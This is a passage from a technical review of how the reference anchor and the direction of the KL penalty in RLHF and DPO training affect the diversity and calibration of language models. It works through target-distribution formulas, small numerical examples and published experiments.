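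Korbak and colleagues separate two decisions that RLHF usually combines: which distribution the model should have and how to approximate it. The anchor is part of the first decision because it appears in the target distribution, while the starting point of training is part of the second. On this view, a developer who switches from an SFT anchor to a base anchor changes the target distribution, even if nothing else about the training run changes.

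They also argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translation, where users may want only the best output, because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty.

Critics in an online discussion of the argument doubted that web text deserves this special status. One argued that a model should usually pick the output that looks best, without randomness. In this critic's view, a developer who wants ten different samples should reward diversity directly instead of relying on closeness to web text. The critic thought the KL penalty was useful mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to stay accurate.

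Defenders replied that web text contains human knowledge, reasoning and values, and that nobody has a reward model good enough to trust by itself. With a prior, the reward model needs to be reliable only on text that people might write. Another defender valued prediction for its own sake. If the policy is the original model conditioned on some feedback, it's still a predictor, and its outputs have a clear interpretation.

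*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) starts from the idea that a model's answers should match the proportions of human preference, and proves that the standard KL penalty doesn't achieve this. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.5, an anchor that is neutral between the two gives A a target probability of 69 percent, and one that already favours A by 85 to 15 gives it 93 percent. The paper's alternative keeps an entropy bonus and drops the anchor, which is equivalent to anchoring to a uniform distribution over all possible responses.

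The resulting text from OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022, was mostly unreadable. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty, and high perplexity usually indicates unnatural text. For Llama 2 7B the difference was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48. The researchers' explanation is that almost all possible token sequences are meaningless and the reward model can't score them reliably.

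The policy needs a prior that rules out gibberish, but both a base model and an SFT model provide one, so the Bayesian interpretation gives no reason to prefer either. For calibration, there is a principled reason to prefer the base model, since pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities. The reason is weaker for diversity, because how often a kind of story appears on the web would match how often users want it only by coincidence.

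The Bayesian reading also depends on an explicit KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that developers can get much the same effect by stopping training at a chosen KL divergence, but says the Bayesian result probably does not strictly hold in that case.

### What changing the anchor removes

The difference between the two anchors can be written as a reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, express a fine-tuned model as its base model multiplied by an exponential factor:

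$$\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{s(y)},\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}$$

The quantity s is called an implicit reward. It is positive for responses that fine-tuning made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. This interpretation holds for any fine-tuned model, however it was trained, as long as the base model gives every response nonzero probability.

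Substituting this into the RLHF objective gives an identity that follows in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r+\beta s]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Anchoring to the SFT model with reward r is therefore the same as anchoring to the base model with reward r + βs. Switching to a base anchor removes only the term βs. This holds for every policy, including one halfway through training. Suppose two runs share a starting point, and one uses the SFT anchor while the other uses the base anchor and adds βs to the reward. The training code then computes the same penalised reward for every sampled response in both runs.

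The term βs contains everything the model learned in SFT, including both the preference for a few stock phrasings and the lesson that a request for a story about a frog calls for a story, not more writing assignments. With a base anchor, the policy has to learn that lesson from r alone. Only differences in s between responses to the same prompt matter, because adding a reward that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

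A developer can also remove part of the term by anchoring to both the base and SFT models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the case in which the penalty is a weighted average of divergences from several anchors. The solution has the usual form, but a weighted geometric mean of the anchors replaces the single anchor. With equal weights on base and SFT, that mean is proportional to base times $e^{s/2}$, so half of the implicit reward remains.

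Training pipelines add terms instead. If developers anchor DPO to the SFT model and then anchor reinforcement learning to the DPO model, and both stages reach their targets, the result is the base model multiplied by

$$e^{\,s+r_1/\beta_1+r_2/\beta_2}$$

up to a constant. The base model never drops out of the formula, but each stage adds another factor that can outweigh it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a special case. Over k rounds with the same reward, resetting the anchor to the current policy after each round has the same target as keeping the first anchor and dividing β by k. In its experiments, though, resets earned more true reward than a lower β did, which the formula can't explain.

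For DPO, the anchor enters the loss through the same log ratios, so the identity suggests a similar effect. But *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the usual equivalence between the two methods rests on an implicit assumption. Rafailov and colleagues chose the SFT model as the anchor so that it would match the distribution that produced the comparison data.

Mitchell and colleagues tested something close to an anchor swap. Without further training, they applied the implicit reward of a small chat model to a larger base model, for instance by adding the difference between the log-probabilities of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat and base models to those of its 70-billion-parameter base model. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, this recovered nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that large fine-tuned models have over small ones,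 as judged by GPT-4. Taking the implicit reward from a larger model instead mostly improved helpfulness.

Factual knowledge therefore depends largely on the model used as the anchor. Mitchell and colleagues didn't measure calibration or diversity. They also rescaled the probabilities at each token, which only approximates the formula for whole responses.

### A diversity example

In this example, a prompt has four possible answers, the first three good and the fourth bad. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the SFT model gives them 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the entropy, which is 4 for an even distribution and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. The numbers below are calculated from the target formula, without any training.

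| Distribution | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.6 |
| SFT model | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 1.7 |
| Rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and β = 0.5, base anchor | 0.438 | 0.328 | 0.219 | 0.015 | 3.1 |
| Rewards 1, 1, 1, 0 and β = 0.5, SFT anchor | 0.857 | 0.101 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 1.7 |
| Rewards 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and β = 0.05, base anchor | 0.978 | 0.013 | 0.009 | under 0.001 | 1.1 |
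| Rewards 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 and β = 0.05, SFT anchor | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.0 |

When the good answers have equal rewards, the anchor almost entirely determines how the policy distributes probability among them. The policy with the base anchor has nearly twice as many effective answers as the one with the SFT anchor, and most of its drop from the base model comes from giving the bad answer less often. It still gives the bad answer about eleven times as often as the policy with the SFT anchor (1.5 percent against 0.14 percent).

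The implicit reward accounts for both differences. At β = 0.5, βs is 0.38 for the first answer, −0.55 for the second, −0.80 for the third and −1.15 for the fourth. The SFT anchor gives the first answer an advantage of 0.93 over the second, nearly as large as the difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one. With an anchor halfway between the base and SFT models, using half of s, the policy would have 2.3 effective answers and give the bad answer 0.5 percent of the time.

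The anchor hardly matters in the last two rows, where raters slightly prefer the first answer and the penalty is ten times weaker. Both policies give that answer at least 97 percent of the time. Neither change alone would have this effect. With the base anchor, lowering β while keeping rewards equal would leave 2.9 effective answers, as would unequal rewards at β = 0.5. Making both changes leaves 1.1, because the formula divides the reward gap by β before exponentiating it.

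*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, since the target gives every response some probability if the anchor does. The target also gives every response some probability in the last two rows, but the fourth answer's probability there is less than one in a billion. Nonzero probability is therefore far from enough to ensure that users will ever see a second answer.

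### A calibration example

Suppose a model is given many two-option questions that look alike to it, and the option it rates as more likely is right 70 percent of the time. A calibrated base model gives that option a probability of 0.7. If the reward for that option is higher by 1 and β = 0.5, the odds of 0.7 to 0.3 grow by a factor of 7.4, and the policy gives the option a probability of 0.945. The option is still right 70 percent of the time, so the policy is overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

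With an overconfident SFT anchor that gives the option a probability of 0.9, the same reward raises it to 0.985. The 20-point gap between the two anchors shrinks to 4 points between the two policies. A base anchor still produces a slightly better calibrated policy, but that policy inherits very little of the anchor's calibration.

The reward determines whether a policy keeps its anchor's calibration. If the reward is the same for both options, the policy keeps the anchor's probabilities and is exactly as well calibrated. The rewards only need to be equal among answers to the same question. For example, a reward for giving a single letter instead of a long explanation applies equally to every letter, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

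Human ratings are unlikely to be so neutral. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typicality bias, in which annotators systematically prefer familiar text to unfamiliar alternatives. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists it among the proposed causes of mode collapse. Familiar text tends to have a high probability under the base model, so a simple version of the bias is a reward of c times the log of that probability. With a base anchor, the target becomes

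$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta}$$

For single-token answers, temperature scaling with T = 1 + c/β undoes this sharpening if c and β are the same for every question. For long text, an ordinary sampling temperature wouldn't reverse it exactly, because the temperature is applied to each token and the sharpening applies to whole responses.

A reward for correctness alone also favours certainty, but the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves towards it. The option that is right 70 percent of the time has an average advantage of 0.4, so at β = 0.5 the policy gives it a probability of 0.84, which approaches 1 only as β falls towards 0. Certainty is calibrated if the model can tell the questions apart and answer each one correctly, but the model is overconfident if it is just as certain on questions it can't answer reliably.

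The next table adds a second group of questions, on which the favoured option is right 90 percent of the time and the base model gives it a probability of 0.9. All rows use a base anchor and β = 0.5. The last column shows the second group's probability after applying the temperature that returns the first group to 0.7. A calibrated result would be 0.90.

| Reward | First group (base 0.70) | Second group (base 0.90) | Second group after temperature |
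|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both options | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 × log base probability | 0.89 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Fixed advantage of 1 for the favoured option | 0.945 | 0.985 | 0.78 |

A fixed advantage is the hardest to correct with temperature, because it adds the same amount to the log odds of every question, while temperature divides them. The correctness reward's effect can nearly be corrected this way, since its advantage grows with the base model's confidence. This may partly explain why a single temperature largely repaired the calibration of Anthropic's early RLHF model. The typicality reward would produce the same result, so we can't tell from the repair which kind of reward caused the miscalibration.

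An SFT anchor makes overconfidence harder to correct with temperature scaling. With the typicality reward and T = 1 + c/β, scaling turns the policy into base times $e^{s/T}$ instead of the base model. Part of SFT's change to the probabilities remains, unless SFT only sharpened them. For calibration, the best theoretical argument for a base anchor is probably that any overconfidence it fails to prevent can be easier to correct.

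A developer could also change the reward so that it no longer favors certainty. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this by rewarding the policy for matching the right distribution of answers, where that distribution is known.

### Whether a small KL divergence protects entropy

It is tempting to conclude that a policy with a small KL divergence from a varied anchor must be varied too. There is a correct bound of this kind. Let ε be the total variation distance between policy and anchor, and let N be the number of possible responses. Two standard results, Pinsker's inequality and the Fannes–Audenaert inequality, give

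$$\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}})},\qquad |H(\pi)-H(\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}})|\le\varepsilon\log(N-1)+h(\varepsilon)$$

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, and is never more than 0.69. The second inequality holds for ε up to 1 − 1/N. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026), a paper on communication channels, uses a slightly looser form of it.

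The bound is useful for a choice among four answers. If the KL divergence is 0.02, ε is at most 0.1 and entropy can change by at most 0.44 nats. In the diversity example, a policy this close to the base model would keep at least 2.3 of the base model's 3.6 effective answers.

The same bound constrains almost nothing for long responses, because N grows exponentially with length. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are $50{,}257^{200}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, and log N is about 2,165. With the same divergence of 0.02, the bound allows entropy to fall by 217 nats. A model whose text averaged one nat of entropy per token could lose all 200 nats of its entropy without violating the bound.

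Other versions of the bound have the same weakness. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) replaces log N with the range of the loss, which here is the gap between the highest and lowest log-probabilities the policy gives any response. That gap also tends to grow with length. If responses can be any length, N is infinite, and a bound needs an extra condition, such as the limit on the mean in *From Classical to Quantum* (2021). Pinsker's inequality also gives no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats. The only ceiling on the divergence reported for Anthropic's early RLHF runs was a typical one of 100.

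Even a tight bound on total entropy would miss a collapse of meaning. Suppose 1 percent of an anchor's stories end with a wedding, and a policy writes only those stories, in the same proportions as the anchor does. Its KL divergence is exactly

$$-\log\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(\text{wedding})=\log 100\approx4.6$$

whatever the length of the stories. Always writing the same story costs far more. If the anchor gives each of its 200 tokens a probability of one half, the divergence is 139 nats.

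*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that if collapsing a chain of reasoning changes the probabilities at a constant fraction of its tokens, the KL penalty grows at least in proportion to the chain's length. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing word-for-word repetition than at preventing differently worded stories with the same ending.

The choice of anchor does affect the KL penalty for that second kind of collapse. If SFT has already raised wedding endings to 20 percent, the penalty for writing only weddings is 1.6β with the SFT anchor and 4.6β with the base anchor. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the base anchor adds only 0.06 to the penalty, which a slightly higher reward for weddings than for other endings could easily offset.

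## When the reward outweighs the anchor

The fourth premise of the case for a base anchor is that changing the anchor changes what survives in practice. In the previous section's diversity example, the anchor mattered a great deal when good answers earned equal rewards, but hardly at all when their rewards differed slightly and the KL penalty was weak.

### Small reward gaps under a weak penalty

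*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives an extreme but realistic example in which the anchor assigns two responses the same probability, but one earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the target distribution makes the better response about $10^{43}$ times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that mode collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it.

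If β is large enough, the response that the anchor favours can still be more likely than one with a higher reward. The two are equally likely in the target when β equals the gap in their rewards divided by the gap in their log-probabilities under the anchor. In one simulation, the response that the anchor favoured had a reward of 0.75 and the other had a reward of 1. By the formula, they are equally likely at β = 0.132, and the policy switched from the first to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

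The same formula shows when switching anchors matters. Suppose the base model makes a conventional story 3 times as likely as an unusual one, while the SFT model makes it 100 times as likely. The table gives the unusual story's share of the target probability if these are the only two options.

| Reward for the unusual story | Base anchor | SFT anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, any β | 25% | 1% |
| 0.2 higher, β = 0.1 | 71% | 7% |
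| 0.2 higher, β = 0.02 | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Switching anchors changes the odds by a factor of 33 in every row. This makes a large difference in the first two rows, and in the second it reverses which story is more likely. In the last row, which uses InstructGPT's β, the reward multiplies the odds by 22,000, so users would almost always see the unusual story with either anchor.

### Adjusting the reward to favour all good answers

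GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead of the anchor. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, MARA picks the one that the anchor makes most likely, z. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and every response y above it receives

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\left[\log\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y)\right]$$

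The bonus for rare responses exactly cancels the anchor's preferences among good responses, so every good response has the same probability in the target. In the example above, if both stories pass the threshold, each gets 50 percent with either anchor. If training reached this target, a base anchor would have no advantage over an SFT anchor in dividing probability among good responses.

Giving every response equal probability favors ideas that can be expressed in more ways. A plot that can be told in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of a plot that can be told in only one. The bonus is also largest for text to which the anchor assigns the lowest probability, which is risky if the reward model sometimes gives high scores to nonsense.

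GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with one point for either number in the right format. Across several values of β, all but one run with the ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format.

They also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on user requests. GRPO and RLOO are reinforcement-learning algorithms that compare each response with others to the same prompt. The "held-out reward" is a second reward model's score on separate prompts, and the last column estimates the number of distinct ideas.

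| Method | Held-out reward | Diversity by embedding | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised quality, but the evidence on diversity is mixed. Every trained model was less varied than the original when measured by embeddings. The gain in distinct ideas with the usual penalty is about the size of the standard error (0.23 to 0.25), although the gain with the forward penalty is larger. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found between 4 and 12 percent more unique high-reward molecules than the standard algorithm, but broader measures of chemical diversity did not consistently improve.

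### Why equal rewards can still cause collapse

The target distribution doesn't fully explain the collapse in the 1-or-2 experiment. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target keeps the anchor's odds between them. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The others evidently settled on 2, although no value of β makes 2 more likely than 1 in the target.

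Training dynamics offer an explanation. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple policy that adjusts its probabilities to raise expected reward, with no penalty. For two outcomes i and j,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. Two right answers have the same advantage, so the likelier one pulls further ahead.

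For instance, suppose two right answers start at 30 and 20 percent, and a single wrong answer has the other 50. Under the equation, when the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, the right ones are at about 82 and 17 percent. Simply removing the wrong answer would have left them at 60 and 40.

A KL penalty adds a term to the equation that pulls the odds back towards the anchor's, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. But a weak penalty may pull too slowly to matter in a run of ordinary length, which would fit the 1-or-2 results.

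One proposed remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by how often the outcome appears among the samples for the same prompt. The policy can then settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the method reduced the policy's distance from that distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method needs outcomes that repeat. Sampled stories are almost always unique, so dividing by frequency would scale all their rewards equally unless developers first grouped the stories by meaning.

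### Raters' preference for typical text

Human ratings can favor some acceptable answers over others because of the typicality bias introduced in the previous section. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of mode collapse to this bias. It models the reward as the response's true usefulness plus α times its log-probability under a base model. When the anchor is that base model, the α term sharpens the anchor's distribution by raising its probabilities to the power 1 + α/β.

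To measure α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They tested whether raters found the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, a response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points.

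These estimates use the average log-probability per token, whereas the KL penalty adds up over the whole response, so for 200-token responses, 0.57 must be divided by 200 before it goes into the formula. At β = 0.02, the exponent is then 1.14, a mild sharpening similar to sampling whole responses at a temperature of 0.88. At β = 0.001, it is 3.9, a severe sharpening equivalent to a temperature of 0.26.

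Even when responses are matched on correctness, raters may prefer more typical text because it is clearer or better organised, rather than because it is typical. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets against five base models and found that the preferred response was more likely under the base model 54 to 62 percent of the time. That comparison didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

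Typicality bias also can't explain the diversity lost before developers use any preference data. On a poem-writing task, the diversity score of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after Tulu 3's SFT stage, then to 10.8 percent after DPO, the only one of the two stages that uses preference data.

Still, typicality bias weakens the case for a base anchor, because raters favour text that the base model already makes likely. More data won't remove the bias. Skobelev and colleagues note that a reward model that estimates human preferences perfectly will reproduce it.

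### Forward and reverse KL

Many researchers blame lost diversity on the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty, KL(π‖anchor), is the reverse KL. It averages over the policy's own responses and stays finite even if the policy gives some of the anchor's responses zero probability. The forward KL, KL(anchor‖π), averages over the anchor's responses and becomes infinite in that case. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering".

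These labels describe what happens when a model is too simple to match its target. If a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible model can match both peaks with either divergence.

In preference optimisation, the divergence is a penalty that competes with a reward, and changing its direction changes the target. With a forward penalty, the target becomes

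$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep the anchor's ratio, so a forward penalty doesn't help rare good answers catch up with common ones.

When rewards differ, the forward penalty favors the better response much less strongly than the reverse penalty does. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the anchor and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, with β = 0.001. The better one is 200 times as likely in the target under the forward penalty, and $10^{43}$ times as likely under the reverse penalty. Even with the forward penalty, a user would see the second response only about once in 200 samples. The forward penalty also keeps some probability on bad responses. With a pass-or-fail reward and a small β, a failing response keeps roughly β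 times its anchor probability.

The mass-covering intuition works better when developers choose a target and then train the policy to match it. Dymetman argues that a forward KL from the filtered model (the anchor without its failing responses) would reward the policy for covering every valid response. The standard penalised objective can't use the filtered model directly as its target. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains towards an explicit target with α-divergences, a family that runs from forward to reverse KL. The forward end preserves more diversity but loses some precision.

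### Experiments with other divergences

In an early test of alternative penalties, *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derived f-DPO by replacing the reverse KL in DPO with other divergences. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and sampled 25 responses per prompt. Accuracy is measured on preference pairs, where guessing would score 50 percent. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric compromise between the two directions of KL.

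| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

The forward KL gave the most varied output, but its accuracy was barely above chance. The model trained with it may have stayed varied mainly because it learned little from the preferences. Jensen–Shannon output was barely more diverse than reverse KL output. A fairer comparison would tune β for each divergence until the models were equally accurate.

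Wang and colleagues also state that one policy's ECE can exceed another's by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts. Even if this bound holds, it is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 0.125 nats, where the bound equals 1, the largest possible ECE.

The bound also fails under the paper's definition of ECE. Suppose the right answer is always A, and a model gives A and B 50 percent each. Its sampled answers are right half the time, so its ECE is zero. A second model gives A 51 percent and B 49 percent. Its answers are always right at 51 percent confidence and always wrong at 49 percent, so its ECE is about 0.5. The KL divergence between the models is only 0.0002, so the bound would allow their ECEs to differ by at most 0.04. A small KL divergence alone therefore doesn't guarantee similar calibration, although sorting both confidence levels into one bin would hide the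 jump in this example.

In these experiments, ECE rose during training, and a larger β limited the rise. However, the experiments tested how well models predicted which of two responses people had preferred. A model could do this badly and still give calibrated answers to factual questions.

More recent results look better for the forward KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL queries. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers per prompt from the starting model. On prompts with at least six right answers, it trains the policy only to stay close to the starting model's correct answers. On the other prompts, it trains the policy with a reward and no penalty.

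Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right. Bird is the benchmark used for training, and Spider tests queries on other databases.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 |

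Reverse and forward KL did equally well on Bird. They differed on tasks outside the training set, including mathematics, where the SQL-trained models' average score over several attempts was 48.5 with reverse KL and 61.0 with forward KL. The starting model scored 60.4.

These results don't contradict the analysis of forward penalties, because DPH-RL never trades off the reward against the divergence on the same prompt. Its forward version is close to mixing SFT on the model's own correct answers into reinforcement learning. The divergence weights also differed, at 0.2 for the Jensen–Shannon result and 0.01 for the reverse KL. With a weight of 0.01, the Jensen–Shannon version reached a pass@16 of only 68.1 on Bird.

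One variation applies both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all prompts, which makes it closer to an ordinary penalty. It raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6, above the starting model, but its single-answer score of 57.4 was lower than GRPO's, which is the usual trade-off between reward and diversity. These SQL experiments used an instruction-tuned model as the reference, so they don't show whether a base model would have preserved more diversity.

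### Training with little or no penalty

An anchor should matter most in verifiable-reward training, because all right answers usually earn the same reward. Yet developers often make the KL penalty tiny or drop it. DAPO, a 2025 recipe that Li and colleagues used as a baseline, has none, and neither does the main reinforcement-learning recipe for Olmo 3.

A KL penalty may fail to keep the model near the anchor because of how it is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines how training code estimates the KL term and where it adds the estimate. Subtracting the usual log-probability difference from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. If the code adds the same quantity to the loss instead, that term's gradient averages zero, so the penalty doesn't systematically pull the model toward the anchor at any β.

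GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, puts a different KL estimator in the loss. For each token, the estimator's average gradient is that of a forward KL, although the contexts still come from the policy. Developers who use GRPO's penalty are therefore not optimising the reverse-KL target they may expect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of weighting the KL term correctly when the samples come from another policy in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*.

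Regularisation has regained some support, mostly as a way to improve stability and accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, with the starting model as the anchor. Settings with a correct gradient performed better on both mathematics and college science questions. A KL penalty also helped stabilise asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from samples from an older version of itself. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether the penalty preserved calibration or diversity.

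Without a KL penalty, a pass-or-fail objective gives full reward both to a policy that produces one right answer to each prompt and to a policy that produces a thousand different ones. Which policy emerges depends on the starting point and the course of training. RL-Zero, for example, kept most of the base model's diversity. In such a run, a developer can choose the starting point but not an anchor.

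## Experiments that change the anchor, the starting point or the penalty

The formula for the target distribution predicts how a new anchor would affect a perfectly trained policy. Testing this prediction on real policies requires changing only the anchor, which hardly any experiments do. Most change the starting point along with the anchor, or keep both fixed and vary β.

### The missing comparison

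A direct test would train four policies on the same prompts with the same reward. Two would start from a base model and two from an SFT model made from it. Within each pair, one policy would be anchored to the base model and the other to the SFT model. Earlier work covers three of the four combinations, but never in one experiment.

| Starting point | Base anchor | SFT anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 summariser | No known example |
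| SFT model | A side experiment for InstructGPT | InstructGPT |

No published study seems to have trained all four policies and measured both calibration and diversity in each.

If training reached the target distribution, policies with the same anchor would end up alike regardless of their starting points. If policies with the same starting point ended up alike instead, a developer would gain little by changing the anchor in a run of ordinary length. Longer runs would show whether the starting point's influence fades.

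The comparison is fair only between policies that reach the same reward, because a policy that has learned little will look calibrated and varied whatever its anchor. Each combination therefore needs its own sweep over β. People should also rate some of the responses, because a reward model trained on SFT outputs may misjudge text that resembles a base model's.

The most useful calibration measurement would be expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions before and after fitting a single temperature. In theory, overconfidence should be easier to correct in a model trained with a base anchor than in one trained with a fine-tuned anchor, even where it is no smaller. To measure diversity, researchers should count only distinct, acceptable responses.

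### Changing only the anchor in DPO

The closest existing experiment changed the anchor but kept the starting point fixed. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran DPO on two SFT models, one made from Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2 7B, from Llama 2. They anchored each model to itself, to Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and to Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the best score over several values of β on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following by having GPT-4 compare a model's responses with GPT-4's.

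| Starting model | Before DPO | Anchored to itself | Mistral Instruct anchor | Llama 3 70B anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B SFT | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The choice of anchor affected the results. With the Mistral Instruct anchor, the Mistral model came within a third of a point of the anchor's score of 20.55. The same anchor left Tulu 2 worse than before DPO, and Tulu 2's output degenerated at β = 0.1 or below. Liu and colleagues suggest that an anchor has to resemble the model being trained, for instance by sharing its base model. An SFT model's own base model would meet that condition, but it would be a worse assistant than the SFT model, whereas both new anchors were better assistants than the starting models.

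The best β also depended on the anchor. It was 1.0 with each model's better outside anchor and 0.01 or 0.02 when a model was its own anchor. For the Mistral model, using Mistral Instruct as the anchor instead of the model itself raised the score by 5.6 points at β = 0.1 but by only 0.9 at β = 0.01. The gain rose again to 3.0 at β = 0.005, where the self-anchored run had begun to deteriorate. Because the gain varies this much with β, comparing anchors at a single β could be misleading.

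Two further variants weakened the anchor. Removing it from the loss, which leaves only an entropy bonus, gave a best score of 12.84 and made outputs about twice as long as ordinary DPO did. The other variant used the SFT model without the user's prompt as the anchor, so its probabilities reflected whether a response was plausible text but not whether it fitted the request. This scored 13.63, against 16.25 for the usual anchor. A base model is given the prompt but is less likely to treat it as a request, so this result is weak evidence that anchoring to a base model could lower quality. The study didn't measure diversity or calibration.

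### Whether a poor anchor stops DPO from learning

Cha and Cho argue that DPO hardly learns from a pair of responses if the anchor gives the preferred one a very low probability. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss depends on

$$z=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y_l)}\right]$$

and the size of the update is proportional to $\beta/(1+e^{z})$. If the anchor strongly favours the rejected response, they reason, z is large and the update vanishes.

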